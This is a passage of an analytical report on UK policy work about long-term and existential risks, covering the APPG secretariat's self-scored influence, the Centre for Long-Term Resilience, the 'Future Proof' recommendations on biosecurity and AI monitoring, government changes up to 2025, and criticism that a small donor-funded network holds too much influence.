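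They put the counterfactual impact at 67%, leaving a one-in-three chance that the review would have happened anyway. Before writing the paper, they would have put that chance below 10%, but they raised it because the ease of their success suggested that the government might already have been planning a review. The adjustment was sensible and may have been too small, since many witnesses were making the same complaints to the Lords committee on risk.

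The second success was in Scotland. The secretariat helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and vice-chair of the group, to draft a resolution on future generations, which her party's conference passed in November 2020. The SNP's manifesto then promised a bill requiring public bodies to consider the long-term consequences of their decisions, and the Scottish government later planned a commissioner. Brian and Hilton scored both attribution and counterfactual impact at 95%, although they also wrote that other charities were probably the reason the promised bill had a different title from the one they wanted.

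They claimed one major policy success for every £35,000 spent. Total spending was £101,500, or about £34,000 per success if the new Lords committee on risk, which Rees had proposed, counts as a third. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a success, and at the time all three were promises or new processes.

Hilton revised the scores in December 2025, treating the Lords committee and the review of risk assessment as a single success.

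| Policy change | Measure | Brian and Hilton, 2021 | Hilton, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessment (with the Lords committee in 2025) | Impact | High | Medium, marked as uncertain |
| | Attribution | 85% | 50% |
| | Counterfactual | 67% | 67% |
| Scottish plans for a commissioner | Impact | Medium | Low |
| | Attribution | 95% | 45% |
| | Counterfactual | 95% | 95% |

With two successes instead of three, the cost per success rises to about £51,000. If each is weighted by the share of the work that Hilton now claims, the cost is about £107,000 per full success.

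Attribution fell because CLTR and others had continued to press the government to adopt the recommendations on risk, and several groups had kept up the pressure in Scotland. Unlike the old scores, the new ones therefore cover the work of turning a promise into a policy as well as getting the promise. The impact scores fell because less had changed than Hilton had hoped. Scotland still had no commissioner. A public consultation in 2023 had produced mixed views on creating one, and Hilton thought a bill from the Labour politician Sarah Boyack was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election.

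The revision is more credible than the original, because people rarely mark down their own work without a reason. Hilton was also leaving the project, although the post still invited donations for Baylon. But the revision has the same basic problem as the original. The staff of a small organisation know much more about their own work than about everyone else's, so they will tend to overestimate their share even if they are honest. The group scored only itself, so there was no check that the shares of all the organisations added up to 100%. Nobody can observe what ministers would have done without the group, and Hilton carried over the 95% counterfactual score for Scotland from 2021 without giving new evidence.

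The group also asked its contacts for feedback, and everyone who replied in 2021 said it had helped their work. The percentages it published suggest that only about eleven people replied.

### Closure and return

After Brian resigned in March 2022, Baylon took over, working full-time from late that year, and moved the group towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. It published scenarios for Ukraine in 2040, and Hilton credits it with creating a cross-party foresight group in the Ukrainian parliament. Hilton later wondered whether donors from the effective altruism movement had for a while been paying for work that did not match their interests, and regretted not warning them more clearly.

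In early 2024 Baylon went to the United States to care for her family, and there was not enough steady funding to hire a replacement. The group could not continue without a secretariat and lost its registration in March 2024. Baylon began to revive it in mid-2025. It registered again and resumed events in November, and in December it held a joint event with the Ukrainian foresight group. Hilton mentions new officers but does not name them or describe any role for CSER in the revived group.

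## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Future Proof and government policy

The APPG tried to interest MPs and peers in long-term risks. CLTR, an independent think tank in Whitehall, mainly addresses civil servants, who write the government's risk assessments and much of its policy. It was previously called Alpenglow, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's notice of a $769,000 grant, shows that the legal name still included Alpenglow.

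Both of CLTR's founders came from government. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Angus Mercer, a lawyer, had been an adviser and speechwriter in the international development secretary's office, and Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office.

CSER is a university centre whose staff give policy advice alongside their research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience describes its role in *About* as giving the government "extra hands" and practical policy steps. Much of its work consists of workshops, briefings and reports for officials, according to its *Our Work*. It can therefore comment on a policy while officials are still drafting it, but such advice leaves less of a public record than evidence to a select committee.

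The two organisations have shared several people. Mercer and Dannreuther were research affiliates at CSER in 2021 while they ran CLTR. Jess Whittlestone, one of the first two people CLTR hired, moved there from CSER in March 2022 to lead its AI policy work (Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*). Hamish Hobbs is now CLTR's director of AI policy, according to GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs*. Tildy Stokes, who co-founded the APPG, worked for CLTR as a consultant.

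### *Future Proof*

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made 19 recommendations for the government to act on within a year. Eight other people contributed to the sections on particular subjects, including Whittlestone on AI, Haydn Belfield of CSER on research funding and Sam Hilton, who had run the APPG's secretariat, on risk management. Of the 11 people involved, five had posts or affiliations at CSER, five worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jade Leung worked at OpenAI. Rees and Browne wrote endorsements. Six months later, the Lords committee on which they sat published its own report on extreme risks.

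Future Proof compared 2021 with 1945, when Britain rebuilt its institutions after a catastrophe. It said Covid-19 had created a similar public demand for protection, which would fade as immunity does. It warned against "fighting the last war" by preparing only for another natural pandemic. The pandemic had cost over £300 billion in 2020 alone, it said, while tens of millions of pounds could achieve a great deal.

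Ten of the 19 recommendations are costed, at a total of about £53 million a year plus a single payment of £3 million. On Rees's insurance argument, £53 million a year is worth paying if it cuts the annual chance of a £300 billion disaster by about 1 in 5,600. That is a small reduction, and some of the recommendations would probably achieve it. But Ord and colleagues don't estimate how much any of them would reduce a risk, so a minister can't use the comparison with the cost of Covid-19 to choose between them.

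*Future Proof* left out climate change and nuclear weapons because policymakers already paid them more attention than AI and biosecurity. Ord also thought AI and engineered pandemics were more dangerous. In *Three lines of defence*, written evidence to the Lords risk inquiry, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, but 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He called these "rough personal estimates" and said other experts would differ.

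Ord and colleagues wanted one body to be responsible for all biological threats, at a cost of £1 million a year. Another £1 million would pay for a council to coordinate policy and an officer to link biologists with the security services. They also wanted companies that synthesise DNA to check whether any order contained DNA from dangerous pathogens.

Ord and colleagues' most original proposal was a £3 million prize for software that would help doctors use metagenomic sequencing, which sequences the DNA of every organism in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens. A close but imperfect match suggests a new pathogen. They thought the technique would have identified Covid-19 as a new relative of SARS in the first few patients.

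The biggest change to the machinery of government, at £8.3 million a year, was a system that companies call "three lines of defence":

- Small units inside departments would manage extreme risks from day to day. One in the business department, for example, would work on protecting the electricity grid from solar storms and cyberattacks.
- A Chief Risk Officer would assign risks to ministers and check that their plans were adequate.
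- An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the government's preparations and answer to Parliament.

Ord's evidence to the Lords breaks down the cost of an earlier version. Eight departmental units would cost £2.08 million a year, and the central office and the institute about £1 million each. A further £4.14 million would pay for the first reforms.

One objection is that new risk bodies could become a silo that the rest of government ignores. Ord and colleagues replied that the real problem was accountability, because urgent business pushes out disaster preparation when nobody is in charge of preparing. This is plausible, but civil servants answer to ministers, so it is not obvious how an official could hold ministers to account. In his evidence, Ord relied on the official being very senior and having strong support from politicians and the Cabinet Secretary.

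Ord and colleagues also asked for a team to run disaster exercises (£800,000 a year), a safety regulator for defence software (£5 million a year) and a lower discount rate in the Green Book. The Treasury's rate was 3.5%, and they wanted to remove the part that reflects only a preference for having benefits sooner.

### How the AI proposals were meant to work

The AI section of *Future Proof* covers three kinds of risk. People might misuse AI, for instance by faking videos for political ends. A system might behave in a way nobody intended while controlling important infrastructure such as an energy network. Widespread use of AI might also gradually change society for the worse by concentrating power in a few companies and states. Ord and colleagues argued that the AI of 2021 could already contribute to extreme risks, and also worried about future human-level systems that did not share human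 values.

Ord and his colleagues proposed spending £600,000 a year so that the government could monitor AI progress for itself. By Ord's costings, a mid-ranking official cost around £80,000 a year with overheads, so the money would have paid for seven or eight people at most. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), CSER's response to a government consultation, explained how monitoring would work. Officials would track published research and scores on standard tests, judge how close a capability was to practical use, and measure the harm from systems already in use. Maas and colleagues thought the usual method, calling in experts, was too slow and piecemeal, and that earlier warning would let the government intervene before harm occurred and with a lighter touch than regulation.

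Monitoring is of little use if nobody in government understands the results, so *Future Proof* proposed spending £1.5 million a year to place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service, on the model of the American scheme TechCongress. A further £200,000 a year would pay for stress tests, in which friendly hackers try to break a system at every stage from development to retirement. Ord and colleagues noted that these tests work only if people have an incentive to report faults rather than play them down.

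Two requests concerned defence. One was for a promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, where it could increase the risk of an accidental launch. The other was for a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence's definition required a system to understand "higher-level intent", which no existing weapon could do, so it was of little use in debates about real weapons.

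The report's most expensive item was £35 million a year for computing power, which would be free to researchers working on AI safety or socially beneficial uses of AI. Much AI research had become too expensive for universities, and Ord and colleagues thought this had skewed the field towards short-term aims. They also wanted more money for safety research, but gave no figure. This research would include work on how to inspect the inside of an AI system and how to make it pursue the goals its designers intended.

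### The resilience strategy and the Commons inquiry

In July 2021 the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on a new National Resilience Strategy. Maas and colleagues replied for CSER in September, repeating at least four requests from *Future Proof*: a single biosecurity body, monitoring of AI progress, regular disaster exercises and a new definition of autonomous weapons. Belfield and Whittlestone worked on both documents, so the shared requests were not independent.

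The main disagreement with the government was over existential risks. The Cabinet Office had called some of them "statistically unlikely" and suggested that planning for them might not be practicable. Maas and colleagues accepted this for supernovae but not as a general rule. NASA and the European Space Agency prepare for large asteroid strikes, though the chance of one in the next century is perhaps one in a million. Other risks are small in any one year but add up over time. One model put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year, which comes to about 60% over a lifetime of 78 years. That figure assumes that the yearly estimate is accurate and the risk stays constant.

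The Cabinet Office had also given CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute an "important role" in watching for changes in these risks. Maas and colleagues asked what kind of monitoring it wanted and what it would do if the centres raised the alarm. These were fair questions, since the government seemed to be relying on two university centres for warnings without a plan to act on them.

In early 2022, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a CSER paper by Ord, Mercer and the centre's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, asked the government to look well beyond two years in its risk assessment. It also asked the government to adopt the three lines of defence, which they said officials across Whitehall were already exploring. They suggested Britain could then encourage other countries to copy the system and perhaps work towards a treaty. They quoted Penny Mordaunt, who as a Cabinet Office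 minister had said the government needed to follow the work of organisations like the Future of Humanity Institute. Her remark shows that the network's ideas had reached ministers, but she did not endorse a particular proposal.

Whittlestone's evidence to the Commons inquiry on AI governance, in November 2022, was less specific than *Future Proof*. According to CLTR, it recommended more expertise to support regulators and find gaps in their powers, international work on shared risks, and consideration of whether extreme risks needed regulation across all sectors. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee backed the existing sector-by-sector approach in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the May 2024 notice of its final report. CLTR had said only that broader rules "may be needed", so it is hard to count the outcome as a success or a defeat.

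### What the government has changed

In the December 2025 review, Hilton called the government's progress on risk incremental rather than transformative. Hilton helped write *Future Proof*, and so knows the subject well but isn't a neutral judge. The table compares the network's main requests with what existed by December 2025.

| Request | Position by December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Assess risks well beyond two years | Five years for some risks |
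| A Chief Risk Officer who can hold ministers to account | A head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, without statutory powers |
| Independent audit of risk planning | Promises of outside challenge in 2023 and 2025; Hilton saw no evidence that the government had kept the first |
| Proper coverage of extreme risks, including AI | AI absent from the public risk register, by Hilton's reading, but discussed in two other government documents |
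| A lower discount rate | No public change to spending rules |
| Monitoring of AI progress inside government | The AI Security Institute tests leading models |

The government also published a Resilience Framework, and in 2023 it added guidance on checking risk management to the Orange Book, its manual on the subject. Hilton thought these changes were useful but small.

Most of the changes match the requests only in part, and a match does not show that the request caused the change. For example, the government adopted a longer period for risk assessment, but it had promised its review before *Future Proof* appeared, and the Lords committee and many of its witnesses also wanted a longer period. CLTR may have helped to keep up the pressure, as Hilton believes, but the government could easily have made the change without it.

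The evidence is better for chronic risks, which develop slowly. In spring 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of these risks, with contributions from its AI and biosecurity specialists. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* appeared in July 2025 and, according to Hilton, discusses AI. CLTR therefore had a chance to influence the analysis while officials were writing it. Showing that it did would require checking the drafts for changes officials made after reading its comments.

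CLTR also briefed Labour representatives that spring on a structure based on the three lines of defence. Labour won the election in July 2024, and a year later its government promised exercises to test risk planning and more outside scrutiny of it. The timing is consistent with CLTR having influenced these promises, but the previous government had already promised outside challenge in 2023.

The AI Security Institute goes well beyond what *Future Proof* asked for. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested AI models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The government may well have created the institute because of ChatGPT's release in late 2022 rather than because of *Future Proof*, since ministers could then see without a think tank's help that AI was advancing quickly. CLTR itself mentions ChatGPT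 when it describes the government's progress since the pandemic.

Jade Leung is a more direct link between *Future Proof* and the institute. She contributed to the report's AI section while sitting on CLTR's board, and later became the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became Keir Starmer's adviser on AI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Her appointments show that the government wanted the kind of expertise CLTR had gathered, but not that it was carrying out CLTR's proposals, since Leung had also led governance work at OpenAI, which would qualify her for either job.

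### A small network with shared funders

The same few people and donors appear throughout this work, and critics think they have too much influence. According to the EA Forum, CLTR had received more than $2.8 million by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported the APPG. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles information about the field, lists CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the source of a grant of about $1 million in 2021 (*General Support of Alpenglow Group Limited*). It also records that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, later promised CLTR £4 million over three years and up to £3 million more to match other donations.

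Some of the criticism came from inside the network. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that the study of existential risk depended too much on one contested vision of the future, in which advanced technology allows humanity to flourish on a vast scale. They thought a small, unrepresentative group should not decide for everyone else which dangers matter most.

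This criticism applies only partly to *Future Proof*. Someone who cares only about people alive today could still want a safer electricity grid or checks on DNA orders. But the network's view of the future matters more to its choice of priorities. Ord roughly estimated that AI was a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. A minister who started from different values or probabilities might well have chosen different subjects.

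The criticism applies most strongly to Ord's original plan for the three lines of defence. He told the Lords committee that philanthropists might provide around £5 million towards it, and that about 20 experts were interested in working in the new bodies. One of those bodies would have audited the government. Ord wanted it to be legally independent, with former civil servants on its staff, but an auditor that depended on the network for money and experts would have given the network considerable power over public policy. *Future Proof* instead proposed an endowment for the institute and did not repeat the offer of private money.

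CLTR responds to such concerns by saying that it is independent and non-partisan. It says it draws on "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, chiefly its focus on important, neglected and solvable problems, and also on concern for social justice. It tries to reflect the values "of everyone working in the field", but this doesn't answer critics who think the field itself is too narrow.

Maas and colleagues had given a better answer three months before Cremer and Kemp published, when they advised the government to use citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss an issue and make recommendations. They argued that the public might rank risks differently from officials, and they wanted ministers to be open about any disagreement. Such assemblies would give the public a say in the government's priorities, but donors would still decide which experts had the money to advise ministers.

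A related worry is that extreme risks draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. As the government's AI safety summit closed in November 2023, the chair of the Commons committee, Greg Clark, called for equal urgency on near-term problems (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023)). He was not criticising CLTR, and *Future Proof* had warned about discrimination and unemployment. But most of the AI funding it requested was for computing power, and it proposed nothing specific for people who might lose their jobs.
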